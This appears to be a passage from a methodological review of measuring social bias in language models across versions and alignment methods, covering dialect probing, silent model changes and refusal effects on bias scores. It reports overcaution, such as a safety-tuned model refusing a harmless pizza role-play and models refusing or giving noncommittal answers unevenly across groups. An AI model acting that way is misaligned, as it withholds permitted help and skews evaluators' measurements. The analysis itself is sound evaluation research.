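The last column of this table gives the published averages for five successive OpenAI models. The other columns give averages calculated from the published scores for each identity attribute.

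| Model | Name | Gender | Ethnicity | Sexual orientation | All 16 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.02 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.803 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.707 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.678 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.11 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.838 |
| GPT-5 | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.06 | 0.75 | 0.950 |

The overall average fell until GPT-4o and then rose above its starting point. The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o was not statistically significant, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both scored significantly higher than GPT-4o. The average for gender was lowest in GPT-4 and rose in GPT-4o, while the averages for the other three attributes were still falling.

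Cramér's V doesn't show whether an association follows a stereotype, so it can't by itself establish that GPT-5 is more prejudiced than GPT-3.5. In the earlier GPT models, for example, an average of 9.5% of gay characters and 10.2% of heterosexual characters worked in IT and software. In the three GPT-5 models, the figures were 22.3% and 16.7%. The difference between the two groups grew and changed direction, but working in IT is not a familiar stereotype of gay people.

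The word "diverse" in the prompt makes the trend harder to interpret. A model that has just invented a heterosexual engineer may make the next character a lesbian artist for variety. Scores could rise because newer models follow such requests more closely, or interpret "diverse" differently, even if they describe people the same way in response to ordinary requests. The request could also lower scores by making a model avoid obvious stereotypes.

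Cao and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt, an instruction to act as an expert in user research and an instruction to avoid stereotypes. Neither significantly lowered the scores. But these tests don't show what would happen without the word "diverse", and comparing the models on a neutral request for 20 profiles would be more informative.

The 10,000 profiles are also not fully independent, because the models wrote them in batches of 20. Cao and colleagues checked six of the models with samples of 5,000 to 20,000 profiles and found similar scores, so the results don't seem to depend much on sample size. The comparisons between models would still be more convincing with an estimate of how much each score varies when the same model repeats the whole task.

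### Four lines of open models

The GPT results come from one company, whose models might be unusual. Fan and colleagues examined three successive generations from each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Each model answered 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, with three styles of prompt. Comparing each generation with the next gave 40 changes in score, two per model line on each benchmark.

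The scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points, up or down, from one model generation to the next. To estimate how much change to expect by chance, Fan and colleagues simulated the results as if all three generations of a line were equally accurate. The simulated scores changed by an average of 2.2 points. The newer model scored lower than the older one in 19 of the 40 real steps between generations (47.5%).

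Only two of the five benchmarks, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, test for social bias. The others cover truthfulness, recognising toxic text, and knowing when to refuse a request. Published BBQ scores changed by an average of 14.6 points from one model version to the next and fell in 2 of 8 steps, while CrowS-Pairs scores changed by an average of 4.5 points and fell in 5 of 8. Qwen's accuracy on BBQ rose from 40.7% to 65.0% and then fell to 43.0%, so the middle model's score would have been a poor guide to its successor's.

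The changes may be larger or smaller on other tests. Four of the five benchmarks were non-standard variants. The version of BBQ, for instance, included both questions that can be answered from the text and questions that can't, so its accuracy scores reflect reading ability as well as bias. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, and the researchers compressed them to four bits per number, which can affect measures of bias.

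The comparison with 2.2 points is not a formal significance test either. The simulation treated all answers as independent, but every model answered the same questions several times, so Fan and colleagues describe the figure as a reference value. Their modest, well-supported conclusion is that developers should measure each new release instead of carrying over an old score.

Some developers publish such comparisons in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the results of its standard safety evaluations "mixed" compared with those of Mythos 5. These evaluations cover harmful requests and users' wellbeing as well as bias, so the overall verdict doesn't show whether bias increased. The bias section of another Anthropic system card covers political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity, but not how a model describes social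 groups in stories or personas.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

A model can also change without a new release, and Facchini's audit is the most direct evidence so far that such changes can affect measured bias. Facchini gave models from five providers a startup pitch and a short profile of its founder, then asked whether to invest and how much. Each comparison kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university. The audit ran in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, and used 248,400 requests.

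GPT-4.1 was the only model Facchini could test under the same name throughout. OpenAI offered it as a dated snapshot, which is supposed to stay fixed. The next table shows some of the effects on the amount invested, in standard deviations. Positive values favour the group or university named first.

| Effect in GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university or not | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
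| Women or men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French or White American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma or White American names | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese or US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British or US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The evidence that the overall pattern changed between 2025 and 2026 is stronger than the evidence that any particular bias did. A joint test of nine effects showed an overall change (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest test, which treated the 36 founder names as the sample and corrected for testing nine effects. The advantage for French names, for example, depended on only six names.

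Most effects changed much less in the five weeks between the last two runs than in the year before, which suggests that the yearly change was more than noise. But one repeat is weak evidence, especially since Claude's results shifted so much in the same five weeks. The cause is also unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it ran the model, or the model name may have referred to a different model.

Providers sometimes change the infrastructure that runs a model or redirect requests to a different model. Facchini found in the providers' documentation that OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the same model's output. Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but an evaluator who looked only at the model's answers would not have noticed. None of the providers' contracts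 guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same.

The audit measured funding decisions, not descriptions, so it doesn't show how much the tone or wording of generated text can change under a fixed name. One of its results is still a close parallel to the invented example. When DeepSeek replaced V3.1 with V4-Pro, the gap between the average amounts given to funded founders from elite universities and from other universities fell from about €30,400 to €9,400, but the gap in the share of founders who received any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An evaluator who tracked only the amounts would have reported less bias, even though most of it had moved to the decision about whom to fund.

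Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever a provider announces that it will retire or redirect a model, or when the technical identifier returned with the answers changes. Providers often don't announce when they change their infrastructure, so it also makes sense to run a small fixed set of prompts every week or month and repeat the full assessment if the results change by more than the noise floor. Evaluators who run an open model on their own computers can avoid unannounced changes by keeping the model file and the software that runs it the same.

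## Comparing alignment methods

A new version of a model often differs from the previous one in several ways, including the base model, the training data and the alignment method. In the invented example, version 2 writes much more warmly than version 1, but the bias profiles can't show whether a new alignment method caused the change. To find out, the developer would have to train models that differ only in the alignment method.

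### What a fair comparison needs

All the models have to start from the same base model, and this is worth checking. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers published saved copies from many stages of training, in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. The released base model does not appear to be the one alignment training started from. The chat model's weights (the numbers a model learns) had a median cosine similarity of 0.995 with those of another saved copy, but almost exactly 0 with those of the released base model. A similarity of 1 means that two sets of weights point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Comparing the two released models would therefore mix the effect of alignment with differences that existed before it.

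The comparison should also use the same data and about the same amount of computation for each method. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) is a useful example, because it trained models with SFT and DPO on the same pairs of answers, with the same budget and matched settings.

Developers usually apply DPO after SFT. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) found that DPO alone often did no better than SFT alone on large models, and *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Ye, 2025) shows mathematically that DPO's results depend heavily on the model it starts from. Comparing "SFT" with "DPO" is therefore ambiguous, and it is clearer to test the base model, SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO.

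Each method needs several training runs with different random seeds, which control chance events such as the order of the training examples. Yahia and colleagues compared ten copies of a small model, Pythia 410M, whose pre-training differed only in the seed. Depending on the seed, the model preferred the stereotype in 48.8% to 52.8% of CrowS-Pairs sentence pairs. The range was 45.8% to 65.3% for stereotypes about physical appearance, a category with only 72 pairs. Seeds probably matter less in alignment training, where every run begins with the same weights, but measuring their effect still requires more than one run per method.

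The training run is the unit of comparison here, so collecting more texts from each model doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the sentiment gap has a standard deviation of 0.03 between invented runs of the same method. With r runs per method, the 95% margin for the difference between two methods is

t × 0.03 × √(2/r),

where t depends on the number of runs. It is about 0.068 with three runs per method and 0.044 with five.

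The models being compared should also be about equally helpful. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an early family of open chat models, includes a prompt that asked models to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. A model trained without safety data accepted in character, and an automatic scorer rated its helpfulness 0.84. The model trained with all the safety data declined, explaining that it wasn't appropriate to discuss strong opinions in a professional setting, and scored 0.04. A model that refuses to play the woman can't stereotype her, but that shouldn't count as a success for the training method.

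The evaluator should apply the same three measures, with the same prompts, at every stage of training. Using the same prompts is difficult because a base model doesn't reliably follow requests. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) gave a base model unfinished sentences and its aligned versions questions, so their comparison mixes the effect of training with that of the prompt. One solution is to give the aligned models both kinds of prompt and compare their answers to see how much the format matters.

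### Why finished products can't isolate the method

Comparing existing chatbots takes much less work. Suppose one company relies on RLHF and another on written principles, and the second company's chatbot stereotypes less. The two products also differ in their base models, their training data, the people who wrote or rated the answers, and the instructions each company adds to every conversation. Any of these differences could explain the result.

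When Wang and colleagues asked four models to describe invented people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote more positively about baby boomers than about any other age group, with a median sentiment of 0.14. Cohere's Command R+ wrote least positively about them, with a median of 0.11. These results show that the finished products differ, but not why.

A system prompt can change a model's scores even when its training stays the same. In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024), adding one to Llama-2-13B raised its sentiment and regard scores somewhat and made it refuse less often.

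### How each method could change the measures

SFT trains a model to imitate example answers word for word, so all three measures can move towards their values in those examples. The model will probably become warmer about everyone if the people who wrote the examples were friendly, and it will also learn to describe Black women as resilient if they did.

DPO learns from the difference between two answers. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training reduces the quantity

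−log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability from the starting model, β sets how strongly training responds to the difference, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The quantity falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. If both answers contain the same stereotype, DPO does little to discourage it.

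DPO can also leave unrated answers untouched. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers. A model that assigns a probability of 0.2 to the preferred answer, 0 to the rejected one and 0.8 to the unrated third satisfies DPO perfectly, whereas SFT would push the preferred answer to 1. If the preferred answer were a plain description of a woman, the rejected one insulted her and the third praised her with a stereotype, DPO could remove the insult and still leave the model writing the flattering stereotype most of the time. Real training is rarely this extreme, but the example shows how tone could improve much more than stereotype frequency.

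The matched comparison in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* fits this account of SFT and DPO. The researchers trained models to reflect the views of particular groups, using 52 combinations of base model and group. DPO improved the match with the group's views more than SFT did in 83% of them. SFT changed the style of the answers more, making them less indirect in all 52 cases, by more than a point on a five-point scale, while DPO stayed close to the base model's style. These results measure how a model talks to its users, so they don't show how either method would change descriptions of social groups.

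In RLHF, a reward model can score any answer the language model writes, including ones that no person has rated. RLHF can therefore discourage flattering stereotypes, but only if the reward model gives them low scores. It may not, since Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that most of the reward models they tested favored gender stereotypes. If the raters mainly penalize insults, the tone of the answers will improve but the descriptors may not.

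The effect of training on written principles depends on what the principles cover. A rule against insults would mostly affect tone, while a rule against treating members of a group as alike could also affect the descriptors. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the choices of individual raters. Written principles also make experiments easier, because a developer can change one rule and retrain the model.

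### Matched-guise probing

A model that has learned to describe a group favorably when a prompt names it may respond differently when the group is only implied. Matched-guise probing tests for this by giving a model the same content in two dialects and comparing the traits it predicts for the speaker. The idea comes from experiments in which people listened to recordings in two dialects and judged the speakers' character.

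Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, developed the version for language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. For example, the translation of a tweet beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" starts with "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into prompts such as "A person who says '…' tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model would continue with each adjective on a list. The prompts never mentioned race.

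The association score for an adjective x is

q(x) = (1/n) × Σᵢ log [p(x | aᵢ) / p(x | sᵢ)],

where aᵢ is the i-th text in African American English, sᵢ is its translation, and n is the number of pairs. Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the first text and 0.2% after the translation. That pair contributes ln 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means that the model associates the word more with African American English. Hofmann and colleagues averaged the scores over several prompts, and also ran the test on unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because what people write about can vary with dialect too.

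The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose the traits they thought typical of ethnic groups. The researchers tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the prompt stated that a person was Black, the five adjectives GPT-4 associated most with that person were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When only the dialect indicated the person's race, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the traits associated with the dialect were less favourable than those participants chose for Black Americans in any of the earlier studies.

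African American English also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. The models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs, and when the defendant's statement was the only evidence in a trial, they convicted in 68.7% of cases if it was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard American English. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether a general bias against dialects or nonstandard spelling could explain the results, and concluded that it wasn't an adequate explanation.

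Comparing GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it, gives an estimate of the feedback's effect. Favourability runs from −2 to 2. Stereotype strength is the average association score of the stereotypes from 1933 minus the average for the other adjectives.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability, race stated | −0.221 | 1.047 |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.146 | −1.029 |
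| Stereotype strength, race stated | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Stereotype strength, dialect only | 0.153 | 0.187 |

Both changes for stated race were statistically significant, but neither change for dialect was. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to hide their racism. A simpler reading is that the feedback covered explicit statements about race but hardly any reactions to dialect, so it changed only the statements. Either way, an evaluator who used only labelled prompts would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

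The evidence about the cause is weaker because OpenAI changed more between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 than the use of human feedback. The statistical tests were also small, so they can't rule out a modest effect on the dialect results.

### DPO, ORPO and RLOO on one base model

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, ran a more controlled version of this experiment. They trained one base model, Llama 3 8B, with three methods and then repeated the matched-guise test. The methods were DPO and two others:

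- **ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimisation) also learns from pairs of answers, but combines this with imitating the preferred answer and needs no copy of the starting model.
- **RLOO** (REINFORCE leave-one-out) is a form of RLHF. The model writes several answers to each prompt, in this case four, and training favours those that a reward model scores above the average of the others.

All three used an Anthropic dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. None of them changed the dialect results much. Before this training, Llama 3 associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with standard American English. This pattern remained after each method, although ORPO altered it more than some of the others. Using three rounds of DPO instead of one, or two other preference datasets, also made little difference. In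 nearly every trained model, less prestigious jobs were more strongly associated with African American English when the tweets in the two dialects had different content.

They also tried DPO with and without SFT first. The table shows the average change in association scores, with the spread of the changes after the ± sign.

| Test | DPO alone | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Traits, same content | 0.175 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.005 |
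| Traits, different content | −0.026 ± 0.201 | 0.044 ± 0.005 |
| Traits, race stated | −0.365 ± 0.232 | −0.032 ± 0.005 |
| Jobs, same content | −0.022 ± 0.074 | 0.077 ± 0.009 |
| Jobs, different content | −0.239 ± 0.309 | 0.081 ± 0.013 |
| Jobs, race stated | 0.190 ± 0.796 | −0.025 ± 0.019 |

For traits with the same content, a change of 0.175 means the ratio between the two dialects' probabilities rose by about 19% for a typical trait. When SFT came first, the ratio rose by about 5%. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases, making them harder to change.

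The averages alone don't fully support this, since the average change for jobs with the same content was larger after SFT. But an average can be close to zero when large increases and decreases cancel out. The spread is smaller after SFT in all six rows, which is better evidence that individual scores moved less. SFT may still have already taught the model much of what DPO would have, leaving less to change.

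A shift in either direction isn't necessarily an improvement, because the average includes both flattering and unflattering traits. For example, Meta's chat version of Llama 3, which had far more training, came closest to treating all traits the same when the content matched, but it associated nearly all of them more with standard American English.

The three methods weren't perfectly matched. RLOO used a reward model that other researchers had trained, so it learned from different judgments than DPO and ORPO did. DPO's answers also earned the highest reward, which means the methods didn't reach the same quality. Barnhart and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Training the whole model might have changed its biases more.

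### Bias across the stages of training

Yahia and colleagues followed bias from the start of pre-training to the finished chat model, using more than 780 saved copies of various models. Most of their results come from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model gave the stereotypical sentence the higher probability.

OLMo 2 1B went through SFT, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check. These are its CrowS-Pairs scores, beginning with the saved copy that alignment training appears to have started from:

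| Stage | All pairs | Gender | Race | Nationality | Sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 0.597 | 0.622 | 0.600 | 0.532 | 0.484 |
| After SFT | 0.591 | 0.647 | 0.567 | 0.565 | 0.409 |
| After DPO | 0.599 | 0.659 | 0.563 | 0.579 | 0.419 |
| Released chat model | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.563 | 0.579 | 0.409 |

The overall score hardly changed. The model preferred the stereotype in 1,002 of 1,677 pairs before alignment and 1,001 afterwards. During reinforcement learning, the score stayed between 0.593 and 0.599. With this many pairs, the 95% margin for a single score is about 0.023.

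The total stayed steady partly because changes in different categories offset each other. The number of stereotypical preferences fell by 19 for race and 7 for sexual orientation but rose by 11 for gender and 10 for nationality. These changes may be due to chance, but the steady total does not prove that nothing changed. The final stage also provides little evidence about RLHF. Its rewards were based on checkable answers rather than people's preferences, so there was no obvious reason for it to affect stereotypes.

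Results from other models were similar. On StereoSet, alignment increased the average preference for stereotypes about professions by 14.1% in OLMo 2 1B and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 1.5B, but reduced it by 8.9% in Llama 3.2 1B. The preference for racial stereotypes fell slightly in all three. Both before and after alignment, every model had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes, followed by stereotypes about profession and then race.

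Yahia and colleagues trace the bias to early pre-training. In OLMo 2 1B, it rose most sharply during the first 7% of that stage, while the model was also learning basic language skills. To look for a cause, they counted how often the words in each test sentence appeared within 40 words of each other in a sample of the training text. They compared this with the number expected if the words were unrelated:

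PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))].

Here, u is a group word such as "Italy" and v is a trait such as "lazy". The model tended to prefer stereotypes whose words appeared together unusually often, even after the researchers accounted for how common each word was. This correlation was absent in the untrained model, appeared early in training, and largely remained after alignment.

In another experiment, the researchers added noise to the group word, which disrupted the preference for the stereotype, and then restored the original internal activity at one point in the model. Activity copied from the base model restored the chat model's preference about as well as the chat model's own activity did. This suggests that both models produce the preference in much the same way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*.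 They trained a correction that reduced stereotyping in base models, and it still worked when they added it to the chat versions.

Pre-training data made a larger difference than alignment. Among 25 models with one billion parameters that differed only in their pre-training data, CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 0.520 to 0.598. Yahia and colleagues therefore argue that effectively reducing bias requires changing pre-training.

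That conclusion may be too strong for generated text. A chat model can give a stereotypical sentence a high probability when it is one of two options, yet never write that sentence in answer to a request. The researchers also tried BBQ, which requires the model to answer questions, but the two smaller OLMo 2 models often favoured a particular answer letter whatever the question. That preference could produce a bias score near zero even in a model that stereotypes.

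Thaler and colleagues directly tested text generated by three versions of an earlier model, OLMo 7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT and DPO. Each version generated 50 texts for every combination of 220 occupations, 23 prompts and four sampling settings, which gave over 3 million texts. The researchers then counted the texts that contained only male or only female words.

Women appeared even less often in the base model's output than in its training data. In a sample of that data, only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Alignment seems to have increased mentions of women, though the change in prompt format could also explain some of the increase. The output of both aligned versions still tended to place women and men in stereotypical occupations.

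### Two models with different written principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) is an early example of a well-controlled comparison, although it compares two sets of principles rather than two methods. The researchers trained one model with the principles Anthropic had published for its Claude models, and the other with principles based on statements that a sample of Americans had submitted and voted on. They kept everything else the same, including the pre-training data, the human feedback on helpfulness, the number of training steps and the random seeds.

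The two sets of principles shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's principles had lower BBQ bias scores than the other model in all nine social categories, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. Raters found the two models about equally helpful, with scores of 6.0 ± 9.1 and 8.0 ± 9.2 on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. The models also performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge and maths.

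The study also included Claude Instant 1.2, a finished product with the same architecture and pre-training data. The researchers used it only as a rough reference, because its product features could have distorted the comparison.

Using the same seed for both models removes one source of difference, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold for other seeds. The nine categories all come from the same two training runs, so they don't confirm the result independently. The public model also declined to answer political questions more often, so refusals may explain part of the result.

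### Llama 2's sentiment before and after tuning

Meta tested the tone of its Llama 2 models before and after chat tuning, which combined SFT and RLHF. Meta's later *Code Llama* paper (2023) lists the models' average sentiment on BOLD's prompts about five religious groups. The next table summarises these averages. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest.

| Model size, in parameters | Average before | Average after | Gap before | Gap after |
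|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 13 billion | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 34 billion | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Tuning made the text more positive about every group at every model size, but the gap between groups nearly doubled in the two larger models and barely changed in the smallest. In the smallest model, the group with the lowest average before tuning had the highest afterwards. In Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 for programming, instruction tuning also raised the sentiment for all five groups at all three sizes, but it widened the gap at two sizes and narrowed it at one.

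The evidence for wider gaps between groups is weaker than the evidence for a warmer tone, because BOLD's prompts differ between groups and the difference between the highest and lowest group averages tends to exaggerate real gaps. The figures also can't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF.

### What the studies leave unmeasured

None of these studies covers all three measures, and several don't analyse generated text at all.

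| Comparison | Tone | Stereotypes | Descriptor distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Favourability of predicted traits | Probability of documented traits | No, only a fixed list of adjectives |
| Llama 3 8B with DPO, ORPO or RLOO | Favourability of predicted traits | Probability of listed traits and jobs | No |
| OLMo 2 1B at each training stage | No | Preference between two sentences | No |
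| OLMo 7B before and after alignment | No | Gender words in generated texts about occupations | No |
| Two sets of written principles | No | Stereotyped answers to BBQ questions | No |
| Llama 2 before and after chat tuning | Sentiment of generated text | No | No |

These studies give some reason to expect that alignment improves tone more than it reduces stereotyping. The largest gap in the evidence is on descriptor distribution, since the studies don't show whether SFT, DPO, RLHF or written principles make the words used for different groups more alike.

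An evaluator could begin to fill this gap without training a model, because OLMo 2's developers have released the model from each training stage. Generating one text per prompt for the 500 pairs in the invented example would produce 4,000 texts across four stages. These would show how all three measures change as one model passes through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Because they would come from a single training run with the methods in a fixed order, ranking the methods would require new models trained from the same starting point, with several seeds for each method.

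## Telling less bias from more refusal

Alignment training changes both what a model writes and how often it refuses, and refusals alone can improve all three measures. Suppose the developer in the invented example trains a version 3 that writes just as version 2 does when it answers, but refuses half the prompts about X and a tenth of those about Y.

| Invented example | Version 2, X | Version 2, Y | Version 3, X | Version 3, Y |
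|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Refusals | 0 | 0 | 250 | 50 |
| Answers with a listed stereotype of X | 170 | 50 | 85 | 45 |
| Rate over all prompts | 34% | 10% | 17% | 9% |
| Rate over answered prompts | 34% | 10% | 34% | 10% |

Over all prompts, the difference between the groups falls from 24 points to 8. That would be within the 10-point limit for release, which versions 1 and 2 both exceeded. But the answers are no better, because the rate over answered prompts hasn't changed. The model also treats the groups less equally than before, because someone who asks for a text about X now gets nothing half the time.

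Refusals can shrink the sentiment gap too. Suppose a model refuses the same share r of prompts about each group, with the same wording for each, and the evaluator scores the refusals along with the other texts. The gap then becomes (1 − r) times its former size. At a refusal rate of 40%, Version 1's gap would fall from 0.20 to 0.12. The descriptor divergence also shrinks, because the refusals add the same words to both groups' texts. But if the model refuses prompts about one group much more often, the divergence can rise, and "sorry" may appear among that group's distinguishing words.

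Leaving refusals out avoids these distortions but creates a new one if the model refuses the prompts most likely to produce stereotypes. Suppose version 3 refuses 250 prompts, including 125 of the 170 that led version 2 to stereotype X, and answers the other 250 as version 2 did. Then 45 of those answers would contain the stereotype, and the rate over answered prompts would fall to 18%. The developer can detect this by recalculating version 2's rate on the 250 prompts that version 3 answered, which would also be 18%.

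*How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, by Alina Leidinger and Richard Rogers, was an early study that reported refusals alongside sentiment and regard. It drew on research into search engines, which had often responded to bad press by blocking particular autocomplete suggestions. Leidinger and Rogers gave seven open chat models unfinished questions about more than 170 groups, such as "Why are" followed by the group's name. They left refusals out of the sentiment and regard scores to avoid skewing them. When they added a safety instruction, Llama-2-13B's refusal rate rose from 71.6% to 98.7%, and its regard score from 29 to 81. The second regard score covers little more than 1% of the responses, so it would be very misleading without the refusal rate.

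### Refusing some groups more than others

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro protect all groups equally from harmful requests. They wrote 800 templates, such as a request for a blog post arguing that a group doesn't deserve good healthcare, and inserted 41 groups one at a time. In one case, a model refused to list stereotypes about Mexicans but listed some about the French.

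Mexicans were among the three most refused nationalities in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least refused. Among religious groups, requests about Jews and Muslims were refused most often and those about Taoists least often. Most models also refused requests about transgender people more often than requests about men or women, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

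Refusing a request for abuse protects the group it targets, so the groups with the fewest refusals fare worst on these requests. On ordinary requests, the groups with the most refusals fare worst because each refusal withholds something useful.

In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) examined how bias scorers handle unequal refusals. They asked three small models about situations such as renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a history of mental illness. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused. It declined 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In a second set of prompts, which asked what action to take, it declined 58 requests about North Koreans and 33 about Americans.

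The researchers then ran seven scorers with and without the refusals. On the first set, one word list scored the answers about North Koreans 2.16 times as high for bias as those about Americans. Including the refusals lowered this ratio to 1.95, so the group the model refused more often appeared to face less bias. One judging model's ratio fell from 2.38 to 2.03. Another word list, HurtLex, gave North Koreans a higher score with the refusals included, but only because it contains "can", which matched part of "I can't".

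The evaluator has to compare refusal rates between groups directly, because even a better scorer can't show which group the model refuses more often if it scores one response at a time. The experiment doesn't establish why Llama refused, and sanctions against North Korea may have triggered some of the refusals. The result also comes from a single small, compressed model.

### Disclaimers and noncommittal answers

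A model can also answer a prompt without describing the person. "She is a unique person with her own story" counts as an answer without a stereotype, so bland answers like this lower the stereotype rate even when refusals are excluded. Disclaimers mainly affect measures that count words. Adding a 50-word disclaimer to a 100-word text cuts the share of stereotype words by a third without removing any, and a friendly disclaimer can raise the text's sentiment score.

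Some noncommittal answers are hard to recognise because they look impartial. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) tested how far models from OpenAI and Anthropic trust what a person tells them. The person draws a coloured chip from one of two urns and reports its colour, and the model estimates how reliable the report is. Models often chose exactly 0.5, which treats the report as uninformative, and sometimes explained that they had not used the person's race.

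In the most extreme case, a model did this 46% of the time for a person described as Black and 9% of the time for one described as White. When models made another estimate, their estimates showed slightly more trust in the Black person. An audit of only those estimates would therefore have found a small bias in the Black person's favour.

If π is the share of noncommittal estimates and d is the average of the others, the overall average is

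(1 − π) × d + π × 0.5.

Suppose, with invented values of d, that the model's other estimates average 0.72 for the Black person and 0.70 for the White person. With the refusal-like rates of 46% and 9%, the overall averages are 0.62 and 0.68, so the gap reverses. The experiment measured trust rather than descriptions, but an evaluator can use the same calculation for any score with a neutral value.

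Warning the model that reports are sometimes inaccurate made things worse, roughly doubling the share of noncommittal estimates. But scoring the model's trust against the truth over 12 rounds helped. By the last rounds, the racial gap in trust was below 0.02 in four of the five model configurations the researchers tested this way.

Bland answers can be a partial improvement because they expose readers to fewer stereotypes, but they also make the model less useful, possibly more so for some groups than for others. To check for such a difference, the evaluator can label noncommittal answers separately and compare the average number of descriptive words per text across groups.

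### Accounting for every prompt

For each group, the evaluator should report the refusal rate, the stereotype rate over answered prompts and the stereotype rate over all prompts. The rate over all prompts shows how often a request leads to a stereotype, which helps estimate how much stereotyped text the model produces.

Disclaimers need to be counted separately from refusals because the two can affect different groups. With the first set of prompts that Kashif and colleagues used, 28 of 160 answers about Americans opened with a disclaimer about being an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans.

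When a model refuses often, it also helps to report the range of stereotype rates it could have had if it had answered every prompt. In the invented example, version 3 refused 250 of 500 prompts and gave 85 stereotyped answers about X. Its rate would have been 17% if none of the missing answers contained a stereotype, and 67% if all of them did. This wide range shows how little we can infer from the 250 answers about the other 250 prompts.

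All these figures depend on recognising refusals correctly. Leidinger and Rogers used both a list of typical refusal phrases and a trained classifier, and the two agreed on only 77% of responses. For Llama-2-13B with the safety instruction, the refusal rate was 98.7% by the phrase list and 51.3% by the classifier. Adding the instruction raised the rate measured by the phrase list but lowered the rate measured by the classifier.

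Kashif and colleagues' original refusal filter looked for "can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed 20 refusals that Llama had written with a curly one. All 20 were about North Koreans. Correcting the filter raised the ratio between the two groups' refusal rates from 1.15 to 1.76 on the second set of prompts. People should therefore check a sample of texts from each group, including those the filter classified as answers.

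Refusals also vary by chance. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, ran the same small models repeatedly on questions where "unknown" was the right answer. Depending on the model, from under 1% to 27% of "unknown" answers became stereotypical ones in another run. A comparison of individual prompts between model versions also needs a measure of how much answers vary between runs of the same version.

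### "Unknown" answers and forced choices

Multiple-choice tests have their own form of refusal. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the correct choice is "unknown".

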